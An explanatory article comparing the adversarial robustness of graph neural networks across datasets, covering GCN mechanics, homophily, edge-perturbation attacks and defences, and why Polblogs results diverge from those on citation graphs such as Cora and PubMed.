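# Comparing the adversarial robustness of graph neural networks across datasets: why small social graphs and large citation graphs give different results

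## What does it mean for a graph neural network to be robust?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for networks, such as papers that cite one another or blogs that link to one another. Its most common task is node classification, in which it predicts a category for each node (the topic of a paper, the political leaning of a blog) from the attributes of the node and its neighbours. Somebody who can add or remove a few links can therefore change a node's prediction without changing the node's own attributes. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its correct predictions when somebody makes such changes on purpose.

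Research on the robustness of GNNs dates from about 2018, when Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann published Nettack, one of the first attacks on them. Defences followed quickly, and in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published ones into families. Which attacks and defences work best depends a good deal on the graph, and some of that dependence comes from how researchers set up their experiments and measure robustness.

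### How a GNN classifies nodes

Two matrices describe the input. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Most work in this area ignores the direction of links, so every edge appears as two entries, one on each side of the diagonal. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of attributes per node. In Cora, a small citation graph, a row records which words occur in a paper's abstract; in PubMed, a larger one, a row holds weighted word frequencies, according to *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026).

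Labels are scarce. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which is still the usual undefended baseline, and trained it on 20 labelled nodes per class. That makes 140 of Cora's 2,708 papers and 60 of PubMed's 19,717. The model sees the features and links of every node and has to fill in the missing labels. One layer of it computes

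$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the current description of each node, one per row, and starts as $X$. The matrix $\tilde A$ is $A$ plus an edge from each node to itself, so that a node keeps part of its own description. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges, including the one to itself. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that typically sets negative values to zero.

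For each node, a layer computes a weighted sum of the node's own description and its neighbours' descriptions, then applies a transformation that all nodes share. Node $j$ contributes to node $i$ with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's degree, counting its self-link. Any single neighbour therefore has little effect on a node with many edges. Kipf and Welling use two layers, so a prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away.

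Graph neural networks owe much of their accuracy to the edges. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 0.56 for a two-layer network that ignores the edges and 0.80 for a two-layer GCN. An attacker who corrupts the edges is therefore corrupting the information that makes the GCN more accurate.

In a toy example, nodes 1, 2 and 3 belong to class A and form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 belong to class B and form another, and one more edge joins 3 to 4. Each node's only feature is its class, and the GCN is simplified to one layer with no learned weights, so it predicts the class with the larger weighted sum. For node 3, the sum is $2/\sqrt{12} + 1/4 = 0.83$ for class A and $1/4 = 0.25$ for class B, so the GCN correctly predicts A.

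Now an attacker adds the edges 3–5 and 3–6. The sum for class A drops to 0.64 and the sum for class B rises to 0.61, so the model still narrowly classifies node 3 correctly. If the attacker also deletes the edge 1–3, the sums become 0.46 and 0.67, and the model gets node 3 wrong. The attacker needs all three changes, because no two changes anywhere in this graph would cause this error.

### Edge homophily

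Summing over neighbours helps most when neighbours tend to share a class. Edge homophily measures that tendency as the share of edges that join nodes of the same class:

$$h = \frac{|\{(u,v)\in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|}$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $y_u$ the class of node $u$. Six of the seven edges in the toy graph stay within a class, so $h = 6/7 = 0.86$. After the three-change attack the graph has eight edges, five of them within a class, and $h$ falls to 0.63. A graph with little homophily is heterophilous.

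The measure is easy to read but awkward to compare. With two equally large classes and edges wired at random, $h$ comes out near 0.5; with 40 such classes it comes out near 0.025. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, recommend a corrected version, adjusted homophily:

$$h_{adj} = \frac{h - \sum_k \bar p(k)^2}{1 - \sum_k \bar p(k)^2}$$

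where $\bar p(k)$ is the share of all edge ends that belong to class $k$. The sum is the homophily that chance alone would produce. In the toy graph each class owns half the edge ends, so $h_{adj} = (0.86-0.5)/0.5 = 0.71$. The correction can matter enormously. For a two-class graph called questions, Platonov and colleagues find an edge homophily of 0.84 and an adjusted homophily of 0.02, which is to say almost none. For Cora it hardly matters (0.81 against 0.77). Papers on robustness mostly print the uncorrected $h$, and the table below does too.

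### The attacker's problem

With $A'$ for the changed graph and $f_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{A'}\ \ell_{attack}\left(f_\theta(A', X),\, y\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$$

The loss $\ell_{attack}$ grows as the predictions get worse. The expression $\|A'-A\|_0$ counts the entries in which the two matrices differ, and the budget $\Delta$ is the number of edges the attacker may add or remove. The factor 2 is needed because each edge appears in two entries. Some definitions also let the attacker use the budget to change features, but research focuses almost entirely on edges. Of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues test, only one came with any discussion of feature changes.

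Attacks are either global or targeted, depending on which nodes' predictions enter the loss. A global attack uses one shared budget to lower accuracy over many nodes. Its effect is usually measured by adversarial accuracy, the share of nodes that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A targeted attack, which some papers call local, tries to change the prediction for one chosen node. Its effect is normally measured by the misclassification rate, the share of initially correct targets that the model gets wrong after the attack. A more robust model therefore has a higher adversarial accuracy but a lower misclassification rate.

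Attacks also differ in when the attacker changes the graph. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes it after the model has trained on the clean graph, so $\theta$ stays fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so $\theta$ depends on $A'$ and the attacker has to anticipate what the model will learn from the corrupted graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore consider evasion easier for the attacker.

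Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the labels, a black-box attacker has neither, and a gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the trained model. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes how to attack without the trained model. The attacker trains a stand-in (the surrogate), computes the changes on it, and hopes that they also fool the real model (the victim), which is called a transfer attack.

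At the other end is the adaptive attack, whose designer has full knowledge of the victim model, including its defence. Researchers define the term differently. Ngo and colleagues use it for an existing attack that they optimise directly on the defended model, and they leave attacks crafted to get round a defence's core mechanism out of scope. Mujkanovic and colleagues use it for exactly those crafted attacks, and every defence they examined lost a large part of its reported advantage under them.

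Six attacks recur in the literature:

- Nettack goes after one target at a time in greedy steps on a surrogate, picking the most harmful edge or feature change at each step while keeping the graph's degree distribution close to the original.
- FGA, the fast gradient attack, computes once how the loss responds to each entry of the adjacency matrix and flips the edges with the strongest response.
- Metattack is a global poisoning attack that treats the graph as a setting to tune and computes gradients through the whole training run.
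- PGD (projected gradient descent) lets matrix entries take values between 0 and 1, improves them by gradient steps that respect the budget on average, then draws ordinary graphs from the result and keeps the most damaging one.
- PR-BCD runs a similar optimisation on a random block of possible edges at a time, which lets it work on large graphs.
- SGA cuts out a small subgraph around the target and searches only there, again for the sake of scale.

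Eight defences matter for what follows:

- GCN-Jaccard deletes edges, before training, between nodes whose features overlap too little.
- Pro-GNN learns a cleaned-up adjacency matrix along with the model, with penalties that favour few edges, low rank (a simple overall structure) and similar features at both ends of an edge.
- GNNGuard filters edges by similarity inside every layer, using the nodes' current descriptions.
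- GRAND blanks out random features, mixes in neighbourhoods of several sizes, and trains the model to give the same answer for every altered copy.
- GARNET rebuilds the graph from its leading eigenvectors, links each node to its nearest neighbours in that representation, and prunes the doubtful edges.
- RUNG replaces the average over neighbours with an estimate that gives no weight to neighbours too unlike the node itself.
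- GCORN keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which limits how far a changed input can move the output; its designers had attacks on features in mind.
- Soft Median replaces the weighted mean with a smooth version of the median, which a few outlying neighbours cannot drag far.

### The graphs

Each undirected edge counts once in the table, and mean degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. The Polblogs row covers the largest connected part of the graph.

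| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree | Classes | Features | Edge homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | 2 | none | 0.91 |
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 3.9 | 7 | 1,433 | 0.81 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 2.7 | 6 | 3,703 | 0.74 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 4.5 | 3 | 500 | 0.80 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,157,799 | 13.7 | 40 | 128 | 0.65 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 31,371 | 27.6 | 5 | 2,325 | 0.28 |
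| Squirrel | 5,201 | 198,353 | 76.3 | 5 | 2,089 | 0.24 |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 99.6 | 41 | 602 | – |

Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv are citation graphs whose classes are research topics (in PubMed, the type of diabetes a paper deals with). Their edge counts and homophily values come from Platonov and colleagues. In Reddit, the nodes are posts, and an edge connects two posts if the same user commented on both.

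Chameleon and Squirrel, the standard heterophilous graphs, are sets of Wikipedia pages that link to one another. The edge counts come from *p-Laplacian Based Graph Neural Networks* (2021), and the homophily values come from *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which uses somewhat larger edge counts. The classes in both graphs are ranks of page traffic, which *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls artificial, and many nodes share the same neighbours. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023) reports so many duplicate nodes that test data leak into training, and finds that removing the duplicates drastically changes which models do best.

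Polblogs is the small social graph that most often behaves differently from the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present *RGDM*, a defence that adds synthetic nodes to an attacked graph. They list Polblogs with 1,222 nodes, 16,714 edges, 2 classes and 1,222 features. The node and edge counts agree with *On the Power of Edge Independent Graph Models* (2021), which lists 33,428 edges, exactly twice as many, because it counts every edge in both directions.

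*On Strengthening and Defending Graph Reconstruction Attack with Markov Chain Approximation* (2023), the source of the homophily value, lists Polblogs as having no node features. A feature count equal to the node count almost certainly means that the features are a placeholder identity matrix, in which each blog's only attribute is its own index. Kipf and Welling use the same placeholder for random graphs without features. It lets a GCN run, but it makes every pair of blogs equally dissimilar under a defence that compares raw features.

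Trimming explains many of the other discrepancies between papers, because attack studies often keep only the largest connected part of a graph. The full Polblogs has 1,490 blogs, and the 268 that trimming removes have almost no links. Citeseer loses over a third of its nodes, from 3,327 to 2,110, and its mean degree rises from 2.7 to 3.5. Cora shrinks to 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. Papers sometimes mix the two versions. Ngo and colleagues list the node counts of the full Cora and Citeseer beside the edge counts of the trimmed ones, which gives Citeseer a mean degree of 2.2, wrong for both versions. Dataset names can also be misleading. The graph that Mujkanovic and colleagues call "Cora ML" has a mean degree of 4.08, the same as trimmed Cora.

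Some differences in reported graph statistics come from how papers count edges. The mean degree of ogbn-arxiv is 13.77 in *Rethinking Efficient Graph Coarsening via a Non-Selfishness Principle* (2026) and 7.9 in *GraphIP-Bench* (2026). *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives 6.89 for the same graph with different labels, because it divides the number of edges by the number of nodes without first doubling the edge count.

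The gap is even wider for Reddit. *GraphLoRA* (2024) lists 114,615,892 edges, nearly ten times the figure in the table. Counting each edge twice would explain at most a factor of two, so the two papers must be using different versions of the graph. *IDEA* (2023), another defence paper, uses only a subgraph of Reddit because some of the models it compares could not handle very large graphs.

How edges are counted matters mainly because many papers set the attacker's budget as a percentage of the edges, say 5%, rather than as a plain number of changes. On Polblogs, 5% is 836 changes if each edge counts once and 1,671 if it counts twice.

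### Why an attack gives an upper bound

Strictly speaking, a network's robustness is its accuracy after the most damaging set of changes the budget allows. The toy graph has only 15 possible edges, so one can try every combination. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, so an exhaustive search is infeasible even with a budget of a few dozen changes. An attack therefore finds a damaging set of changes, but not necessarily the worst one. The accuracy after the attack is an upper bound on the true robustness, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

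Results from Ngo and colleagues show how loose the bound can be. They attacked a trained GCN on Cora, changing at most one edge per target. A naive baseline that picks edges by degree and features, without gradients, caused the GCN to misclassify 13% of the targets. SGA reached 26%, Nettack 30% and PR-BCD 32%. The model and budget were the same for every attack, so the PR-BCD result gives the tightest bound on the worst case, in which a single edge change per target can cause at least 32% of the targets to be misclassified.

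The same mistake is possible on the toy graph. An attacker who can only add edges to node 3 runs out of class-B nodes to connect after two additions, and the prediction is still correct. Judged by that attack alone, node 3 looks safe at any budget, but three changes are enough to make the prediction wrong if the attacker is not limited to adding edges.

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter a prediction. The share of nodes that are correctly classified and have a certificate is a lower bound on robustness. Checking every pair of changes in the toy graph gives a certificate for node 3 at a budget of two. Since an attack with three changes succeeds, two is the largest budget that node 3 can withstand. On real graphs, there is usually a gap between the lower bound from certificates and the upper bound from attacks, and often only one of them is available. Ngo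 and colleagues leave certificates out of their benchmark because most of the defences they test do not provide them.

Most published comparisons therefore compare upper bounds on robustness, which do not establish which defence or graph is more robust. If one defence keeps 80% accuracy under an attack that never got past its edge filter, and another keeps 70% under an attack designed to break it, the first may still be the weaker defence. Similarly, a large graph on which only one or two attacks can run can look more robust than a small graph tested against all of them.

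## How do results on a small social graph differ from those on citation graphs?

On Polblogs, attacks that rewire a large share of the edges do more harm than on the usual citation graphs, while attacks that change only a few edges around one node do almost none. Wang and colleagues found both effects in the same experiments on Polblogs, Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, averaging over 10 runs. The table shows their results for the plain GCN, in percent. Metattack and PGD are global attacks with a budget of 25% of the edges, and Nettack can make up to five changes per target.

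| Graph | Clean, all test nodes | Metattack | PGD | Clean, Nettack targets | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 95.7 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 |
| Cora | 83.5 | 47.5 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 55.5 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 56.9 | 59.0 | 81.0 | 47.6 |
| PubMed | 87.2 | 75.5 | 69.0 | 88.1 | 68.3 |

Polblogs is the most vulnerable of the four graphs to Metattack but the least vulnerable to Nettack. Metattack lowers the GCN's accuracy by 46 points on Polblogs, 36 on Cora, 15 on Citeseer and 12 on PubMed. Nettack lowers it by only 4 points on Polblogs, but by 26 on Cora, 33 on Citeseer and 20 on PubMed. The rankings differ largely because Nettack's five edge changes are few for a blog with the average 27 edges, while Metattack's budget of 25% of the edges allows 4,178 changes in a graph of 1,222 nodes.

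Metattack does about half of its damage on Polblogs by changing the first 5% of the graph's edges, which lowers the GCN's accuracy to 73.1%. Changing the same percentage lowers accuracy by 7 points on Cora, 4 on PubMed and 1 on Citeseer.

The Nettack columns cover only test nodes with more than 10 edges, from which Wang and colleagues sampled 10% as targets. Such nodes are common in Polblogs but rare in Cora and Citeseer, where the mean degree is about 4 or less. This is probably why the GCN's accuracy before the attack is 81.0% on the Citeseer targets but 72.0% on the whole test set. A typical paper in these citation graphs has far fewer edges than the targets and is probably easier to attack than the figures suggest. The Polblogs figure also leaves out blogs with few links.

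The Metattack result for PubMed also needs a caveat, because Wang and colleagues used an approximation of the attack that takes less computation. PGD does more damage than this approximation on PubMed, but less than full Metattack on the other three graphs. Polblogs is still the most fragile graph under PGD, losing 32 points compared with 13 to 19 on the others.

### Defences change places

The ranking of defences also depends on the graph. The next table gives accuracy after Metattack on 25% of the edges. It includes three defences not discussed earlier. SG-GSR and STABLE try to repair the attacked graph before classifying its nodes, and HANG updates the nodes' descriptions with equations from Hamiltonian mechanics.

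| Model | Polblogs | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG-GSR | 87.8 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 87.2 |
| STABLE | 80.0 | 69.6 | 65.6 | 86.0 |
| GCORN | 66.6 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 70.8 |
| HANG | 65.8 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 85.1 |
| Pro-GNN | 63.2 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 86.8 |
| GCN | 49.2 | 47.5 | 56.9 | 75.5 |

SG-GSR ranks first on every graph. Pro-GNN ranks second on all three citation graphs but fifth of six on Polblogs. GCORN ranks third on Polblogs but last on PubMed, almost five points below the GCN with no defence. Someone choosing between Pro-GNN and GCORN from the Polblogs results would pick GCORN, which scores 16 points lower than Pro-GNN on PubMed. These differences are large compared with the 1.0 to 2.6 points that RGDM, the method being tested, adds to SG-GSR.

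Neither change in rank is as reliable as it looks, though. Pro-GNN's change depends on how many edges the attack alters. With 15% of the edges changed, Pro-GNN still has 86.0% accuracy on Polblogs and ranks third of the six, as it does on PubMed. Its accuracy is 79.6% with 20% changed, and it drops another 16 points only when the share rises to 25%.

Wang and colleagues report GCORN's accuracy on four graphs at five budgets, under both Metattack and PGD. In 19 of these 20 settings, its accuracy under the two attacks differs by at most 0.1 points, although the standard deviations are mostly between 1 and 2 points and the other models' results often differ by several points between the attacks. Such different attacks are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other. If both sets come from PGD, GCORN should be compared with the GCN under PGD,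 and it is then no longer worse on PubMed, where the GCN's accuracy falls to 69.0%.

The ranking of models also varies much less between graphs under PGD. Apart from GCORN, the models in the table above that appear in both experiments are HANG, Pro-GNN and the GCN, and at a 25% budget they rank in that order on all four graphs. The change in ranking between Polblogs and the citation graphs is therefore partly due to Metattack as well as to Polblogs. For example, Metattack barely affects HANG on PubMed, where its accuracy stays at about 85% at every budget from 0 to 25%, but PGD lowers it to 72.7%.

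Under Nettack, the defences perform similarly on Polblogs. With five changes per target, all six models score between 93.0% and 96.8%, and SG-GSR scores slightly higher than it does with three. On Citeseer, their scores on the same test range from 47.6% to 73.8%.

### What an accuracy of 49% means

After Metattack, the GCN has nearly the same accuracy on Polblogs (49.2%) as on Cora (47.5%), but the two numbers mean very different things. Polblogs has two classes of roughly equal size, so a coin toss scores about 50%. Cora has seven classes, and a uniform random guess scores about 14%. One way to put the graphs on a common scale is to ask how much of its advantage over guessing a model keeps:

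$$r = \frac{a_{attacked} - 1/K}{a_{clean} - 1/K}$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $K$ the number of classes. For the GCN under Metattack, $r$ is $-0.02$ on Polblogs, 0.48 on Cora, 0.73 on Citeseer and 0.78 on PubMed. The attack wipes out everything the GCN had learned about Polblogs and about half of what it had learned about Cora. Uniform guessing is a generous baseline for Cora, whose largest class holds about 30% of the papers. Measured against a model that always names that class, the GCN keeps about a third of its advantage.

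On a two-class graph, a model that has lost all useful information ends up with an accuracy near 50%. An attacker can push accuracy lower, but once a model is near 50%, its accuracy no longer shows the effect of a larger budget. Raising the Metattack budget from 20% to 25% of the edges lowers the GCN's accuracy by 12 points on Cora but only 2 on Polblogs, where it was already at 51.3%.

GraphBel, a defence based on graph diffusion, reaches the floor even sooner. Its accuracy is 85.1% on clean Polblogs, 51.8% after changes to 5% of the edges, and 51.4% after changes to 25%. On PubMed, it stays at about 84% or 85% throughout. Differences between weak models on heavily attacked Polblogs are therefore mostly noise.

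### No features to fall back on

Unlike the citation graphs, Polblogs has no node features, so an identity matrix is used as a placeholder. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced Pro-GNN, uses this placeholder, and *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023) follows that example.

With this input, the first layer's weight matrix has one row for each blog. Training a network that ignores the edges adjusts only the rows of labelled blogs, so its predictions for the other blogs are no better than guesses. A GCN gets all its information about an unlabelled blog through edges, which are what the attacker changes.

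On a citation graph, a model can still use a paper's words to classify it, however badly an attacker has damaged its links. In the experiment from *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, a network that used no edges still reached an accuracy of 0.56. A defence that removes too many edges can therefore still do fairly well on a citation graph, but not on Polblogs, where the nodes have no text or other features to classify them by.

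The missing features also disable parts of some defences. According to *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, neither GCN-Jaccard nor the full Pro-GNN can run directly on a graph without features. The paper therefore includes a variant, Pro-GNN-fs, without the penalty that favours edges between similar nodes. Wang and colleagues report Pro-GNN in a single column for all four graphs, so the Polblogs result must come from either this variant or the full model with a similarity penalty based on placeholder features. Pro-GNN's fifth place may therefore be due more to the lack of a useful similarity penalty than to any property of social graphs.

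### Separating size from type

It is tempting to read all this as a difference between small graphs and large ones, or between social graphs and citation graphs. Polblogs and ogbn-arxiv cannot settle which. The citation graph has 139 times as many nodes, half the mean degree, 40 classes instead of 2, lower homophily, and real features. Any of these could explain a difference in robustness. Better-matched pairs hold some of the factors roughly constant:

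| Pair | Roughly equal | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Cora and PubMed | type, degree, homophily | size, number of classes |
| Polblogs and Chameleon | size, degree | homophily, features, number of classes |
| Flickr and ogbn-arxiv | size, degree | type, number of classes |
| Cora with and without its features | everything else | features |

Flickr is a graph of 89,250 online images with a mean degree of 10.1. The last pair needs only one graph and an identity matrix, and would most clearly test how much the missing features matter on Polblogs.

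In Wang and colleagues' tables, PGD lowers the GCN's accuracy by 18.7 points on the trimmed Cora and 18.2 on PubMed, which has about eight times as many nodes. This gives no sign that size by itself protects a graph, though it is only one pair of graphs and one attack, and PubMed has fewer classes. PubMed looks far more robust than Cora under Metattack, but the two graphs were subjected to different versions of that attack.

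The second pair is harder to use because Wang and colleagues tested LHS, a defence designed for heterophilous graphs, on Chameleon but report no result for it on Polblogs. On Chameleon, Metattack with a budget of 25% of the edges reduced the accuracy of LHS only from 72.3% to 70.0%.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to compare robustness across graph sizes and types. They objected that most earlier work used graphs of fewer than 10,000 nodes and that every paper chose its own splits and constraints. Their benchmark, GRB, has three citation graphs (Cora with 2,680 nodes, Citeseer with 3,191 and AMiner with 659,574) and two social graphs (Flickr and Reddit). They used versions of Cora and Citeseer without duplicate papers, and with text embeddings instead of word indicators as features.

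All attacks in GRB are black-box evasion attacks. The attacker sees the graph and the training labels but not the model, so it computes the attack on a GCN surrogate and transfers it. The models never see the test nodes during training. In one scenario, the attacker modifies existing edges or features. In the other, it adds new nodes and chooses their edges and features, but leaves the existing ones unchanged. For this second scenario, Zheng and colleagues print the results of the five strongest attacks against the ten best defences on each graph. A defence's score is a weighted average of its accuracies under these attacks. Before scaling, the weights are 1 for the most damaging attack, 1/4 for the next, 1/9 for the one after that, and so on.

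To build the test set, Zheng and colleagues discard the 5% of nodes with the lowest degrees and the 5% with the highest, divide the rest into three equal groups by degree, and draw test nodes from each group. Readers can then compare low- and high-degree nodes within a single graph, where the type, size and classes stay the same.

TDGIA is an attack that places new nodes around vulnerable parts of the graph. On Reddit, it lowers the average accuracy of the ten best defences by 7.9 points in the low-degree group and by 0.2 points in the high-degree group. On AMiner, the losses are 6.7 and 0.5 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that nodes with few edges are generally more vulnerable.

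Degree matters a great deal, but it does not fully explain the results on Flickr. SPEIT, the attack that won a 2020 competition on an academic graph, leaves the average accuracy of the ten best defences unchanged in Flickr's low-degree group but lowers it by 3.2 points in the high-degree group.

The ranking of models differs across the five graphs, and Zheng and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about a model's robustness without considering the graph. One pattern in the leaderboards follows the type of graph rather than its size. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, ranks first or second on all three citation graphs when trained on attacked graphs, including both tiny Citeseer and AMiner, the largest of the five. Yet it is missing from the top ten on both social graphs, Flickr and Reddit. The leaderboards do not show whether it did badly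 on those graphs or was never run on them, so the pattern is only a lead for further study.

Accuracy losses are harder to compare between the graphs, because Reddit is larger and denser than Cora and its attacker also has a much smaller budget relative to the number of existing edges. On the full test set of Cora, the attacker may add 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each, equal to 23% of the graph's existing edges. On Reddit, the limit is 1,500 nodes with up to 200 edges each, equal to 2.6% of the existing edges. Under the worst of the five listed attacks, the accuracy of a GCN with layer normalisation, which rescales each node's values to keep them stable, drops from 83.6% to 59.5% on Cora and from 95.7% to 91.1% on Reddit.

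Zheng and colleagues used one budget per graph because they found that the ranking of methods hardly changed with the budget. Pro-GNN's fall on Polblogs between budgets of 20% and 25% shows that this isn't true of every graph. GRB can't be used to test that case because it leaves out Polblogs and all five of its graphs have informative features.

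## How much damage does the same budget allow on different graphs?

A budget of 25% of the edges grows with the density of a graph, while a budget of five changes per target does not. If a graph has $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, its mean degree is $\bar d = 2m/n$, and a budget equal to a share $p$ of the edges comes to

$$\frac{pm}{n} = \frac{p\,\bar d}{2}$$

changes per node. The table applies this to some of the graphs introduced earlier.

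| Graph | Mean degree | 25% of the edges, in changes | Changes per node | Five changes as a share of the mean degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 27.4 | 4,178 | 3.4 | 18% |
| Cora | 3.9 | 1,319 | 0.5 | 128% |
| Citeseer | 2.7 | 1,138 | 0.3 | 183% |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 11,081 | 0.6 | 111% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 13.7 | 289,449 | 1.7 | 37% |
| Squirrel | 76.3 | 49,588 | 9.5 | 7% |

A global attacker on Polblogs can make seven times as many changes per node as one on Cora, but the average blog also has seven times as many edges as the average Cora paper. Each change alters the edges of two nodes, so an attacker who spreads the budget evenly changes 6.8 edges at the average blog and 1.0 at the average paper, which is 25% of the node's edges in both cases. Whether the attack on Polblogs does more damage depends on how many changes it takes to flip a well-connected node, that is, to turn a correct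 prediction into a wrong one.

### How many changes flip a node

Suppose a graph has two classes and the model simply averages. Every node sends out a signal of +1 or −1, depending on its class. A node of class +1 adds its own signal to those of its $d$ neighbours, of which a share $h$ belong to its class (here $h$ describes one node, not the whole graph). The sum is

$$1 + dh - d(1-h) = 1 + d(2h-1)$$

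and the model predicts the class from the sign. Adding a neighbour of class −1 lowers the sum by 1, and so does removing a neighbour of class +1. The attacker therefore needs more than $1 + d(2h-1)$ changes to flip the node. Node 3 in the six-node example from the start had three neighbours, two of them from its own class. The formula gives 2 for this node, so the attacker needs three changes, which is also what trying every combination showed.

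| Share of neighbours in the same class | Changes needed, 4 edges | Changes needed, 27 edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 18 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 23 |
| 1.00 | 6 | 29 |

For a fixed $h$ well above one half, the number of changes needed to flip a node grows almost in proportion to its degree. Five changes flip a node with four edges unless all its neighbours share its class. They flip a node with 27 edges only if fewer than about 57% of its neighbours share its class, which is unusual in a graph where 91% of edges connect nodes of the same class. This fits the small effect of Nettack on Polblogs.

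In the toy model, a global attack that changes the same percentage of edges does roughly the same damage on Polblogs and Cora. On Polblogs, an attacker with 25% of the edges can change 6.8 edge ends per node, and flipping an average blog takes about 23. If every change hurts the nodes at both ends, the budget is enough to flip about 30% of the blogs. The same calculation for Cora, where the attacker can change 1.0 edge ends per node and needs about 4 to flip an average paper, gives 24% of the papers. In this model, density alone does not explain why Polblogs loses so much more accuracy.

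Uneven degrees are one possible explanation, because the edges of high-degree nodes enlarge the budget and the attacker can use it on low-degree nodes. Suppose half the nodes of a graph have 4 edges, the other half have 50, and $h$ is 0.8 throughout. The mean degree is 27, so a budget of 25% again changes about 6.8 edge ends per node. The attacker can flip the whole low-degree half with 4 changes per node, which takes only 30% of the budget, and use the rest to flip about 30% of the other half with 32 changes per node. In total, 65% of all nodes flip, compared with 38% if every node had 27 edges.

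Unlike the toy model, a real GCN gives less weight to neighbours with many edges. A new edge from a node that previously had one edge counts about three times as much as an edge from a same-class neighbour with 27 edges ($\sqrt{28/3} \approx 3.1$). The toy model also has no node features, no learned weights, no second layer through which distant changes can act, and no training for a poisoning attack to corrupt. With more than two classes, the neighbours from other classes may also be split among several classes, which makes a node harder to flip.

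Some of these omissions clearly matter. For a Cora paper with 11 edges and $h = 0.81$, the formula predicts that an attack needs eight changes. Yet five Nettack changes lowered the GCN's accuracy by 26 points on Cora targets that all had more than 10 edges. The toy model is useful for comparing degrees, but it poorly estimates how many changes a good attack needs.

### Degree and the choice of targets

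Ngo and colleagues tested how degree affects targeted attacks on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, giving the attacker between one and five changes per target. Poisoning attacks made undefended models misclassify only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets, while low-degree targets were much easier to attack. The gap was even wider when the attacks changed features instead of edges, with average success rates of 12% on high-degree nodes and 95% on low-degree ones.

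Mujkanovic and colleagues instead measured the budget as a percentage of each target's degree and found that the success rate did not depend on degree. For each data split, they drew 20 targets from each of six degree groups (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 to 10, and 15 to 25 edges) and allowed changes of up to 200% of a target's degree. A 70% budget allows seven changes to a node with 10 edges. At a budget of 100%, attacks flipped the same fraction of targets with one edge (one change) as of targets with five edges (five changes).

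The two findings are compatible. High-degree nodes withstand more changes, but not more in proportion to their degree. The appropriate measure depends on what limits the attacker. The count matters to an attacker who pays for each fake link, so well-connected nodes are expensive targets for them. A comparison of architectures or defences across graphs should probably use the proportion, because comparing counts mostly measures degree.

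With a fixed count, the choice of target nodes can decide the result. Most studies use the Nettack paper's selection of 40 nodes: the 10 correctly classified nodes with the largest classification margins, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 random ones. The margin is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. Ngo and colleagues object that this selection may include too few high-degree nodes. They instead use 50 correctly classified nodes: 10 each with the highest degrees, lowest degrees, largest margins and smallest margins, plus 10 random ones.

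Changing the targets lowered the misclassification rate by 9.8 points on average, but the drop varied widely between graphs. The next table shows the percentage of targets that Nettack flipped on an undefended GCN, with one change per target made after training. The figures for 40 nodes come from adding the reported differences back to the results for 50.

| Graph | 40 targets | 50 targets |
|---|---|---|
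| Cora | 37 | 30 |
| Citeseer | 40 | 28 |
| PubMed | 58 | 34 |

PubMed looks 21 points more vulnerable than Cora with the usual 40 targets, but the gap is only 4 points with 50 targets. A reader could easily mistake the larger gap for a property of the two graphs.

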